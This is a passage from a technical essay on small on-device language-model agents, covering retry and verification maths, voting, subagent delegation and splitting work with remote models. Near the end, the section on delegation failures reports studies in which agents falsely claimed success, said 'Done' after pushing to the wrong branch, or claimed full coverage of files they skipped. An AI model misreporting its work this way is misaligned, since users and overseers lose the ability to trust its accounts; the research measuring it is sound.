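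Retries take much longer if the harness can check only the final result. The model would then need about nine complete runs on average, or 93 calls, to get one right. At the slower speeds in the eight-step example, where a step takes roughly 4 seconds, those calls would take more than six minutes. Running the model ten times as fast would cut the total to about 47 seconds, with each step taking about half a second rather than 0.4 seconds because the tools run no faster. Checking each step would cut the slow model's total to about 50 seconds, so good checks can save about as much time as running the model ten times as fast.

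With unlimited tries, the expected time per successful step is t/p, where t is the time per try and p is the probability that a try succeeds. Suppose a small model takes 0.5 seconds per try and succeeds 80% of the time, while a large one takes 2 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The small model averages 0.63 seconds per success and the large one 2.1. The small model would still be faster if its success rate fell to 25%.

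That comparison leaves out the time the check takes. Including it gives:

```
time per success = (t + time to check) / p
```

If a person needs 10 seconds to read each proposed call, the small model takes 13.1 seconds per success and the large one takes 12.6. They take the same time per success when each check takes 7.5 seconds. A fast, less accurate model therefore saves time when software checks the calls, but can be slower overall when the user has to check them.

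Liquid AI recommends its desktop model for what it calls a guided loop, in which the model proposes a call and the user confirms or corrects it. The company argues that an imperfectly accurate model is usable when the loop is fast, because corrections take little time. That is reasonable for one or two calls. But at 80% accuracy, a user supervising a five-step chain would on average approve four calls and correct one, and would spend far more time reading the calls than the model spends proposing them.

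### Errors that speed cannot repair

Retries help only if the model sometimes gets the step right. If 5% of steps fail on every try, a ten-step chain cannot succeed more than about 60% of the time (0.95^10), however fast the model is. A harness that always uses greedy decoding makes this worse, because retrying the same prompt normally produces the same wrong call.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 8B solved competition maths problems on an average of 27% of its tries. Its success rates on individual problems imply that ten tries at each would solve 61% of them, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128. Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same problems, so switching to a different small model would help less than one might hope.

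The gap between a model's success rate on one try and its success rate within many tries also changes as the model improves. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this gap during the training of a 2.5-billion-parameter model at Meta. Late in the first stage of training, success on a single try kept rising while success within 16 tries levelled off or fell. Versions whose gap had stopped growing also gained little from later training. Further training and retries both seem to rely on answers that the model can produce but doesn't usually produce first. A well-trained small model may therefore gain less from retries than its size suggests.

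Most checks are also imperfect. If a check accepts every correct call but also a share f of the wrong ones, Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending up with a correct call within k tries becomes:

```
P(step) = p / s × (1 − (1 − s)^k),   where s = p + f × (1 − p)
```

Here s is the chance that the check accepts a call, and p/s is the share of accepted calls that are correct. More tries can only bring the result closer to p/s. For p = 0.8:

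| Wrong calls the check accepts | One step, up to 3 tries | Ten steps, up to 3 tries | Ten steps, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 97.0% | 74% | 78% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 53% | 55% |
| 50% | 88.8% | 30% | 31% |
| All (no check) | 80.0% | 11% | 11% |

After three tries, almost all of the remaining failures come from errors in the check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a weak model can therefore remain less accurate than a strong one no matter how often it tries. Suppose a model is right half the time and the check accepts 10% of its wrong calls. At most 91% of its accepted calls will be correct, so retries can't make it as accurate as a model that is right 95% of the time on a single try. In the paper's coding tests, weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the checks.

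Using another language model as the check doesn't solve the problem. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. When judges make such similar errors, a majority vote among them can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Ordinary software can check some results with very little computation. For example, it can check that a contact search returns exactly one person and that the next meeting is in the future, but the harness can pass both checks with the wrong Ana. Some failures produce no visible sign. In the home automation system that Kasnesis and colleagues tested, some generated programs counted or averaged sensor readings using a function that always returned an empty list, so they ran without errors and reported zero indefinitely.

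*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses how to combine a quick check with a slower one. The best policy is to accept a result if the quick check gives it a high probability of being correct, reject it if the probability is low, and use the slower check in between. On a phone, the slower check is usually the user. The quick check has to distinguish good calls from bad ones, though. If 80% of calls are correct and the check gives every call an 80% chance of being correct, its estimates are accurate on average but useless for deciding which calls to show the user.

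Retrying cannot fix a message that has been sent. If retries make each of the first nine steps in a chain 99.2% reliable, but the tenth sends a message and is right 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 74% of the time. Asking the user to confirm the draft allows the last step to be checked before the message goes out.

For such actions, consistency matters more than the best result in several tries. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the models solved 85% to 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but 42% to 86% on all five. The smaller remote models had the largest drop from their single-attempt success rate to their rate of succeeding on all five. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 69% to 42%, while the largest models fell by less than 4 percentage points. In *T1-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 31B, which needs a workstation, similarly fell from 61% when one success in several attempts was enough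 to 41% when every attempt had to succeed.

### Voting when there is no check

If the harness cannot tell whether an answer is right, it can ask for the same answer several times and see which one recurs. In Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the harness keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right one wins with probability:

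```
P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

For p = 0.8 and a lead of three votes, this gives 98.5% accuracy per step and 86% over ten steps. Each step takes almost five votes on average, so voting takes much more computation than a perfect check. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than the wrong one. At p = 0.4, the same vote would lower per-step accuracy to 23%.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, and GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap remote model, made all of them without an error. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a chain that long would almost certainly fail without voting, but with a lead of three votes the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

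The result depends on conditions that a phone assistant often cannot meet. Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model never had to plan. Each call included only the current position and the previous move, so old mistakes could not build up in the context. The errors also differed between tries. In two runs over the same 10,000 sample steps, the model got no step wrong in both. The harness could also check whether two moves matched exactly. It could do the same with phone numbers, but two good drafts of a message will rarely match word for word.

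Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B on their running-total task. Their votes shared a growing history, which could have led the model to repeat the same error, whereas Meyerson and colleagues started each call afresh. If that explains the difference in results, an assistant that uses voting should first reduce the context to what the current step needs.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted. Answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. When they repaired badly formatted answers with a script instead of discarding them, more steps had two wrong votes in a row. This suggests that constrained decoding, which forces every call into the right format, may remove a sign that the model is confused.

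The paper recommends choosing the model with the lowest cost per correct answer, c/p, which is the t/p rule with money in place of time. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheapest model per token, but it made enough errors that the whole task would have cost more with it than with GPT-4.1 mini. Similarly, the fastest model on a phone won't necessarily finish a task first.

### The capability threshold

These calculations make it possible to say more exactly when extra speed is useful. With unlimited speed and a check on every step, the best result a chain can achieve is roughly:

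```
highest chain success = (share of steps the model can do at all
                         × share of accepted calls that are right)^n
```

If a model can do 95% of the steps and 97.6% of the accepted calls are right, a ten-step chain succeeds at most 47% of the time. For a user who expects 90%, the product of those two rates would need to be about 99%. The model is above the capability threshold for a task if the chain's maximum success rate is at least as high as the user requires. Speed then determines how close the model gets to that maximum in the time the user will wait.

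So a model needs to be accurate enough at each step for retries to be practical, and its errors have to vary between tries. Something also has to detect failed calls, which small models often do poorly. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, found that models typically responded to only about a third of error signals and corrected the faulty argument even less often. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tested agents with unreliable tools, found that successful agents recovered by using new results to revise their reasoning, not by making more calls.

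The last requirement is stopping at the right time. In *SciAgentGym*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model made almost 17 calls per task and got 23% right, while GPT-5 made between three and four and got 41% right. In *Less Is More* (2026), models with 7 and 8 billion parameters correctly answered 15% of questions about software code when they could call tools freely, fewer than with a simpler method. Some runs kept collecting information without ever answering, which more speed would not have fixed.

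Large models have trouble stopping too. Wan and colleagues analysed 219 failed runs of their longest chains, and the models asked for clarification or reported being stuck only seven times. A harness can instead limit the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.8, the check is perfect and each step gets three tries, about 8% of ten-step chains would end in a question to the user, which is much better than ending in a wrong message.

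### One threshold for each task

The developer who compared a home workstation with Cerebras treated the threshold as a property of the model. There is something to this, since a model that ignores error messages will do so in many kinds of task, and larger models usually do better. But accuracy varies so much between tasks that a single threshold would be misleading. Kasnesis and colleagues measured it for five jobs in the same home automation system, running the local models on a workstation:

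| Model | Recognise the type of request | Choose the kind of action | Control devices | Plan an automation | Write its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61% | 79% | 62% | 30% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92% | 93% | 51% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83% | 89% | 56% | 46% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92% | 96% | 82% | 50% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86% | 89% | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (remote) | 94% | 93% | 99% | 84% | 100% |

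The first two jobs had only 36 and 28 test cases, so small differences there mean little. The differences between jobs are much larger. Qwen3.5 4B recognises requests about as well as the remote model, but controls devices less well than the 2-billion-parameter version. Gemma 4 E4B writes code far better than it plans.

The scores developers report for their own models vary just as widely between conversations in different settings. In τ²-bench, a model acts as a customer-service agent, using tools and talking to simulated customers. Liquid AI reports in *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* that its model of that name, which uses about 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters per token, scores 88% on the telecom tasks and 40% on the retail ones. The company reports scores of 14% and 7% for the model's predecessor, which was the same size. It credits the improvement to reasoning and more training, so a model can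 move from far below a threshold to above it without getting larger.

For the smaller LFM2.5-2.6B, the final stage of training, inside finished harnesses, was aimed at chains. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful runs and makes the behaviour behind them more likely. Software between the model and the harness recorded every token, so the harness itself needed no changes. The model can therefore learn from the consequences of its earlier calls, which training on single calls does not offer. The scores below come from *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*:

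| Benchmark | LFM2.5-2.6B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 77.8 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| PinchBench | 68.2 | 44.2 | 55.1 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| Claw-Eval (English) | 62.9 | 53.1 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 |
| BrowseComp+ (in OpenClaw) | 26.9 | 8.3 | 15.9 | 24.5 | 27.2 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

LFM2.5-2.6B roughly matches a model more than three times its size on most of these tests. But Liquid AI doesn't give its scores from before the harness training, so it is unclear how much that training contributed. The web-browsing test runs in OpenClaw, which the company names as one of the harnesses used in training, and the model might do worse in an unfamiliar one. On the banking tasks, all five models score so far below a useful level that faster hardware wouldn't help.

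These scores also depend on test settings. Outside testers report on Liquid AI's page for the model that they scored 49.4 on the BFCL, where the company had published 56.9. On a structured-output benchmark, their score for Qwen3.5 4B ranged from 86% to 16% depending only on how the software separated the model's reasoning from its answer. A user commenting on the announcement found that the model started well but performed badly later in the session. After overwriting a file, it kept saying that its edit was correct, even after rereading the file. Self-conditioning could produce this behaviour, but one anecdote can't establish the cause.

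A developer can learn more by testing the chain that the assistant will run. Iyengar estimates how much retries will help from a small trial, typically with 8 to 64 tries per task and known correct answers. The same method would work for each step of a phone assistant. A step that succeeds in 12 of 16 tries is worth retrying if the harness can recognise the failures. One that fails all 16 times needs a better model, a clearer tool or a question to the user.

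## Splitting a task among small subagents

Some chains fail because the context grows too long, even though the model can do every step. Delegation avoids this by giving parts of the task to subagents that start with a fresh context.

### One delegation from brief to report

Suppose a user asks: "Who still owes me money for the Lisbon trip?" The evidence lies in mail, messages and notes, so an orchestrator could hand out three searches. Each delegation takes four steps:

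1. The orchestrator writes a brief, as the arguments of an ordinary tool call.
2. The harness opens a new session containing a few standing rules, the brief, and the schemas of two or three tools. The subagent sees neither the user's conversation nor the other searches.
3. The subagent runs its own tool-call chain until it has an answer or reaches a limit.
4. The harness gives the subagent's final text to the orchestrator as the result of the call, and drops everything else from memory.

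The brief for the mail search might look like this:

```
delegate(
  task:   "List every payment the user made for the Lisbon trip, 3-10 May.",
  tools:  search_mail, read_mail,
  return: "One line per payment: date, payee, amount, message ID.",
  stop:   "After 8 calls. Say what you could not find."
)
```

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a subagent's brief state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, lets subagents create further subagents, by default up to a depth of three levels.

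To see how splitting the task affects context size, suppose each of the three searches takes five calls. For each call, the model writes 60 tokens and the tool returns 600. A single agent starts with 2,000 tokens of rules and schemas. An orchestrator starts with only 1,000, because its one tool is delegation, and each subagent starts with 800. Each brief is 100 tokens long, and each report and the final answer are 150. The times assume 500 prefill and 20 decode tokens per second and exclude the time the tools take to run.

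| | One agent | Orchestrator and three subagents in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Longest context | 11,900 tokens | 4,100 tokens |
| Output tokens | 1,050 | 1,800 |
| Input tokens processed, with a KV cache | 11,000 | 12,850 |
| Input tokens processed, without one | 111,200 | 49,600 |
| Time with a cache | 75 s | 116 s |
| Time without one | 275 s | 189 s |

Splitting the task shortens the longest context by about two thirds. With a model like Qwen3-4B, the single agent would need about 1.6 gibibytes of cache at the end, while a subagent and the waiting orchestrator would together need about 0.8. The shorter context is the main advantage for a small model, which has little memory to work in and, as Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found, often chooses tools better with a shorter history. A subagent also has fewer tools to choose from.

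Delegation saves time here only if the harness lacks a cache. The briefs and reports are extra text that the model has to write at decode speed. A single agent's longer context would slow its decode slightly, but it would still finish sooner. Each subagent also needs 1.6 seconds in this example to process its opening prompt before it can start. *SmoothAgent* (2026) hides most of that delay by preparing the subagent's context piece by piece while the orchestrator is still writing the brief.

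### Several subagents, one processor

On a server, each of the three subagents could have its own processor. The task would then take about 56 seconds with a cache, less than the single agent's 75. On a phone or laptop, the subagents share one memory and one set of processors.

Some of the work can still overlap, because decode leaves processor capacity idle that can serve other subagents. Shkolnikov (2026) measured this in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, running the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro. One agent decoded 13.2 tokens per second. Two agents together produced 22.6, so total output rose by about 70% while each agent became 15% slower. If running the three Lisbon searches together doubled their total decode speed, the task would take about 82 seconds, still longer than with a single agent.

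Prefill leaves much less idle capacity for agents to share. When two agents on the MacBook each had to process a 4,096-token context from scratch, together they produced 3.5 tokens per second, compared with 19.6 when their caches were ready. A single agent needed 15.7 seconds to process a context of that length. A data-centre GPU takes about 0.4 seconds, according to Shkolnikov, so it is practical for a server to rebuild contexts that a laptop has to keep cached.

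After the weights and the operating system, the 24-gigabyte MacBook had about 10 gigabytes left for the agents' caches, enough for three agents with 8,192 tokens each. Storing the caches in 4 bits instead of 16 made room for twelve, with little effect on the model's ability to predict text. Shkolnikov also saved caches to disk, which cut the time to restart a 4,096-token agent from 15.7 seconds to about 0.6.

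Total output grows more slowly than the number of agents. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) ran small coding tasks with Qwen3.5 2B under MLX, Apple's software for running models on its chips. Going from 8 agents to 16 raised total output from 109 to 126 tokens per second with the standard software and from 171 to 271 with the paper's own. Speed was not the only limit, since only 5 of the 8 agents and 9 of the 16 finished with the standard software.

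Using the CPU and GPU together doesn't remove the memory bandwidth limit. *EdgeAgent* (Long, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that an Apple M4's GPU could read a large weight matrix at 97 gigabytes per second alone and 95 with the CPU helping. Using both did speed up prefill, from 232 to 305 tokens per second. Speculative decoding also competes with parallel subagents, since both use the same idle arithmetic capacity. *EdgeAgent* therefore divides a fixed budget of 16 guessed tokens per pass among agents, giving more to those whose text is easier to predict. Subagents that write code or tool calls benefit more than an orchestrator that is reasoning.

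Running subagents in parallel on one device helps most when their tools are slow, because one subagent can use the processor while another waits. In a simulated workload with four agents and tool delays of 1 to 100 seconds, Long and colleagues cut the total time from 213 to 121 seconds, partly by giving a waiting agent's share of the processor to the others. The Lisbon searches read data on the phone, so they would involve few such waits.

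### A team of small models against one larger model

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents, all built from Qwen3 models. Each team had an orchestrator with 8 or 32 billion parameters and subagents with 1.7, 8 or 32 billion. One subagent searched the web, one wrote and ran code, and one read files. Each completed its task in a single pass and could not communicate with the others. At every step, the orchestrator received a compact record of the plan, the finished actions and their results. The single agents called the same tools themselves and kept the full history in their prompts.

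The five benchmarks were GAIA (165 questions that require searching, reading files or running code), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME (60 competition maths problems), MuSiQue (200 questions that require combining facts from several documents) and HLE (200 expert-level questions across many fields, from Humanity's Last Exam). In the table, scores are percentages, and each member of the 8B team has 8 billion parameters.

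| System | Reasoning | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 8B agent | Off | 15.2 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 21.8 |
| Single 8B agent | On | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| 8B team | Off | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 8B team | Subagents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| 8B team | Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
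| 8B team | Both | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| Single 32B agent | Off | 20.6 | 47.0 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 32.9 |
| Single 32B agent | On | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 34.3 |

When the orchestrator used reasoning, the 8B team matched the single 32B agent on GAIA, solved six more of the 60 AIME problems, and scored slightly lower on the other three benchmarks.

The AIME result provides little evidence about delegation, however, because the orchestrator made no tool calls on AIME once it reasoned. Its calls on GPQA also fell, from 72 to 5. The record seems to be what helped on AIME. Without it, the team scored 36.7%, the same as the 8B model reasoning with no tools.

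GAIA and MuSiQue are better tests of delegation because the team kept using its tools on them. On each, the team answered only about two more questions than a single 8B agent that also reasoned, but it was faster, taking 14.9 seconds per question on GAIA compared with the single agent's 52.8.

Reasoning added an average of 0.6 seconds per question in the orchestrator, compared with 6.1 seconds in the subagents. The orchestrator's increase was small because better planning cut the number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1, whereas reasoning in the subagents lengthened every call without reducing the number of calls. In one GAIA question about a video, the orchestrator without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With reasoning, it detected that the tool was missing and found the answer with one web search.

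When the orchestrator reasoned, the size of the subagents made little difference. On GAIA, the 8B orchestrator scored 23.0% with 1.7B subagents, 23.0% with 8B and 23.6% with 32B. Without reasoning, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. On a phone, a 1.7B subagent could decode almost five times as fast as an 8B one, but the phone would have to hold a second set of weights, roughly another gigabyte at 4 bits per weight.

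The speeds were measured on two H100 data-centre GPUs and would not carry over to a phone. Żywot and colleagues also calculated them by dividing the total run time by the number of questions, so if several questions ran at once, a person asking only one would wait longer than the reported time. The token counts don't explain why the team was so much faster. Without reasoning, the single 8B agent used about 10,100 tokens per question, and the team used between 9,100 and 11,700 in every configuration. Slower tool calls or longer outputs may account for the difference.

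A score of 23% on GAIA is also low, so few people would rely on the 32B agent, or on a system that only matches it, for such tasks.

### When the model decides how to delegate

*The Harness Effect* (Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The study tested six remote models in a business assistant that could create subagents and merge their reports. A panel of language models judged how much of each task the assistant completed.

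| Model | Score on delegation tasks |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

The paper concludes that models need a minimum level of capability to delegate, and it recommends switching delegation off for models below that level. The three models that scored lowest here also did worse at some other jobs when run in the new harness instead of a conventional agent loop, mostly jobs that involved external tools or fixed multi-step workflows.

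This is weak evidence for a precise threshold. The evaluation had 22 tasks, only some of which involved delegation, and the older loop had no subagents to compare with. The researchers also disclose that they work for Writer, which sells the harness and makes Palmyra X6, the model that ranked first. The gap between 0.86 and 0.42 is too large to dismiss, but the exact ranking deserves little weight.

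The two studies are largely compatible. Żywot and colleagues fixed the structure in advance, so their orchestrator only had to choose among three known subagents and send each a short task, which is not much harder than calling a tool. In *The Harness Effect*, the model has to divide the task, define each subagent's job and combine the results. The scores also measure different things. The 8B team's 23% was impressive only because a larger model also scored 23%, while the 0.42 is a completion rate on other tasks, with no single-agent score for comparison. Both studies suggest that the orchestrator matters most. Without reasoning, the 8B team did worse on GAIA than a single 8B agent.

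Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to delegate in *MS-Eval*. They judged that 89 of 166 office tasks with many tools, such as surveying papers and then producing a spreadsheet and a presentation, called for subagents and 77 did not. They then ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a server model with 284 billion parameters, under four sets of instructions. The last two columns show the paper's scores converted into ratios, for tasks in which the model delegated and succeeded.

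| Instructions | Failed to delegate when it should | Delegated needlessly | Cost relative to a single agent | Sequential steps relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose subagents | 53% | 9% | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| Specialised subagents | 17% | 57% | 2.0 | 1.08 |
| Compulsory planning first | 16% | 61% | 2.4 | 1.38 |
| The researchers' own plan | 2% | 1% | 3.2 | 0.87 |

The success rate stayed close to the single agent's in all four cases. Even with a nearly perfect plan, delegation reduced the number of sequential steps by 13% at about three times the cost. The step count assumes that subagents run in parallel, so a group takes only as long as its slowest member. On one shared processor, most of that advantage would disappear, while the extra tokens would still use time and battery.

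Giving eight large models specialised subagents had widely varying effects. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 94% of the tasks that didn't need it, and its success rate fell by 22 percentage points. Kimi K3 improved by 10 points and cost less, but it hadn't used a subagent in about two thirds of the cases where it improved on the single agent in some way. The new instructions seem to have led it to work better alone. If models of this size misjudge when to delegate, a 4-billion-parameter model probably will too.

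In *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for personal assistants, a model writes a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and the harness, which is ordinary software, then starts each subtask when its inputs are ready. This prevents a common fault in which the orchestrator model does most of the work itself instead of delegating it. For an assistant on a phone, a developer could also write the graphs for common requests by hand, so the small model would only have to run the searches.

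### An on-device design with shared weights

*CAMPHOR* partly follows this approach. Its agents differ only in their prompts. The subagents have fixed roles, and the orchestrator learns during training when to use each one.

Fu and colleagues also shortened those prompts. Tools that exist on every phone need no schema, because the model learns them in training. For tools that depend on the installed apps, the model itself converts each definition into a single vector, which occupies one token position at the start of the prompt. This reduced the tool descriptions from 575 to 23 tokens for the subagent that searches personal data, and from 261 to 13 for the one that completes tasks. The F1 score for complete calls, including their arguments and values, fell only from 39.9% to 38.5%.

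Tool retrieval with a short list of five tools scored lower, at 32.5%. For the Barcelona request, it returned the tool for sending a message, but returned a podcast player instead of the tool for creating a calendar event.

Dividing the instructions by role helped a large model too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% with one prompt that held every tool and 28% with a separate prompt for each role. Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, rose from 10% to 39% after training on the project's data. The comparison with Claude favours Phi-3.5, because GPT-4o generated both the training and test requests.

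The results don't show that separate contexts help, because *CAMPHOR*'s agents pass along a history of earlier calls and results instead of starting afresh. The simulated phones also didn't include awkward cases such as conflicting information or two matching contacts. Although the design is meant for phones, Fu and colleagues did not measure its speed, energy use or privacy protection.

### Failures that delegation adds

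A delegated part can fail in two places where a single agent has no step at all:

```
P(part) = P(brief is adequate) × P(subagent succeeds) × P(report is accurate)
```

Suppose a subagent succeeds 90% of the time, and briefs and reports are each good 95% of the time. Each part of the Lisbon request then succeeds 81% of the time, and all three parts succeed 54% of the time. With perfect handovers, all three would succeed 73% of the time. To make up for the imperfect handovers, the fresh context would have to raise the subagent's own success rate from 90% to nearly 100%.

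Vague briefs are the first risk. "Find the Lisbon payments" leaves unclear which trip, which dates, and whether a refund counts. A single agent could look back at the conversation, but a subagent has only the brief. The delegation tool in *AOrchestra* (2026) has fields for instructions, context, a model and tools, but requires only the instructions and the model. A small model that tends to omit optional arguments, as FunctionGemma did, would probably leave out the context. A developer can make the context field compulsory, or have the harness copy the user's exact words into every brief.

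Details can also get lost when a subagent reports its results. In one *MS-Eval* task about teaching assistants' workloads, GPT-5.6 Sol's research subagent stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. The subagents that built the spreadsheet and wrote the email relied on it, and the task failed after 41 sequential steps. A single agent had solved it in 21. Errors passed on in this way caused 33 of the 45 failures on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could do alone but not with subagents. Zhu and colleagues point out that mistakes in a summary are silent, build on one another, and cannot be repaired once the original text is gone.

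The harness can store the original results and require each report to cite them, as the Lisbon brief does with message IDs. Sayed Ali and colleagues limit reports to 8 kilobytes and keep the sources in a separate file that the orchestrator doesn't have to read. If two payments don't add up, the orchestrator can fetch the two emails instead of repeating the search.

False reports of success are harder to catch, because the report is often all the orchestrator receives. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of simulated personal apps. Among agents that announce when they have finished, 76% of failures came with a claim of success. Some agents reported making a change when they had only read the data. Language models that reviewed the runs were poor at catching these false claims, because they tended to take a long series of actions as a sign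 of success.

A report can also be true in every detail and still mislead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for.

Adding subagents doesn't make models' reports of their work more honest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. When the models skipped files, they claimed full coverage 53% of the time. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring them to use subagents led them to open more of the files, but misleading claims were at least as common.

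These studies tested mostly large models, and nothing suggests that small ones report more accurately. For write tools, though, the orchestrator can use the harness's record instead of the subagent's report. The harness ran the call, so it can record whether `send_message` was executed, to which number, and what the messaging app returned.

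## Dividing work between the device and a larger remote model

When small models delegate to one another, the orchestrator matters more than its subagents. A device with a connection can therefore use a much larger remote model as its orchestrator, or call one only when the local model gets stuck. There are three main ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | Runs on the device | Runs remotely | Waits for the network | Leaves the device |
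|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation: the small model acts first | Every step at first, and usually the decision to ask for help | The steps the small model passes on | Only those steps | The context of those steps |
| Routing: a router picks one model for each request | The routing decision and all easy requests | Hard requests, from first step to last | Every step of a hard request | Nothing for an easy request; the request and all tool results for a hard one |
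| Remote lead: a large model plans and local subagents do the legwork | Searching, reading and checking | Planning, decisions and the final answer | Every step of the lead, but not the subagents' own steps | The request, the subagents' reports, and anything the lead reads itself |

Suppose the user asks who still owes money for the Lisbon trip. If a router classifies the request as hard, the remote model receives every email and message the searches return. With escalation, the small model might send only two payments it cannot reconcile. With a remote lead, local subagents read the mail and send back a list of names and amounts.

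### A large remote model as the lead

In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) tested a remote model that directs subagents on long coding and search tasks. For coding, their harness builds on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which a main model can start subagents. The harness sends the main model's calls to OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and the subagents' calls to a small model on a GPU the user controls. GPT-6.1-Sol writes the subagents' instructions, reads their reports and produces the final code or answer. Neither model needs extra training.

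The table shows the results with two local models on 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. Qwen3.8 27B needs a workstation, while MiniCPM5-2B fits on a laptop.

| System | Tasks solved | Remote cost per task | Remote calls per task | Local calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol alone | 29 | $2.11 | 176 | – |
| With the 27B model | 29 | $0.70 (33%) | 47 | 82 |
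| With the 2B model | 30 | $0.71 (34%) | 48 | 106 |

Working alone, the local 27B model solved five of 30 DeepSWE tasks and the local 2B model solved none. But a model that can't fix a bug may still be able to find the function that contains it. In each task, the 27B model's subagents made about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files, and ran the tests 12 times. A model far below the capability threshold for a whole task can therefore be capable enough for the parts a stronger model hands out.

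This depends on the lead handing out the right parts. Gu and Lin gave GPT-6.1-Sol a short instruction to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, ask for reports of at most 150 words, and check any fact before a fix depends on it. They also ran the tasks without the instruction:

| Model running the subagents | Solved without the instruction | Remote cost | Solved with it | Remote cost |
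|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 29 | 100% | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28 | 55% | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 | 51% | 30 | 34% |

Without the instruction, the team completed seven fewer tasks when it used the 2B model. Agent runs vary, so with only 50 tasks, some of that drop may be due to chance. The instruction also saved money when GPT-6.1-Sol ran its own subagents, and it accounts for about three fifths of the total saving.

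The rest comes from using a cheaper model for the legwork. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that rereading existing context made up as much as 73% of the cost of long real-world coding sessions, even with caching. In their benchmark runs, agents later used only 27% of what their tools returned. When a subagent runs a search, the lead avoids the rereading and most of the unused output.

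The small model would still save money if it were rented instead of run locally. Renting the 27B model would add about 10 cents per DeepSWE task, raising the total from 33% to 38% of the lead model's cost alone. The saving also depends on how much the lead model delegates. Claude Opus 5.5, which plans more before it edits, delegated less, and its cost fell only to 69%. On 694 search questions, GPT-6.1-Sol answered 663 correctly both alone and with the 27B model, but using the 27B model cut the cost to 41%.

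Gu and Lin designed the system to reduce cost, and it does much less for privacy. On DeepSWE, the amount of tool output reaching the remote model fell by only 11% to 12%. An assistant that handles private mail would need a harness that stops the remote model from opening the mail directly.

Tasks take longer when the work is divided. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with the 27B model, compared with 25 for GPT-6.1-Sol alone, and short coding tasks took about twice as long. The subagents ran on server and workstation GPUs, so the delay would probably be longer on a laptop. At 106 local calls per task, every extra 10 seconds per call would add about 18 minutes. Once the lead makes the small model accurate enough to be useful, the delay depends largely on local speed.

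### Long documents read locally

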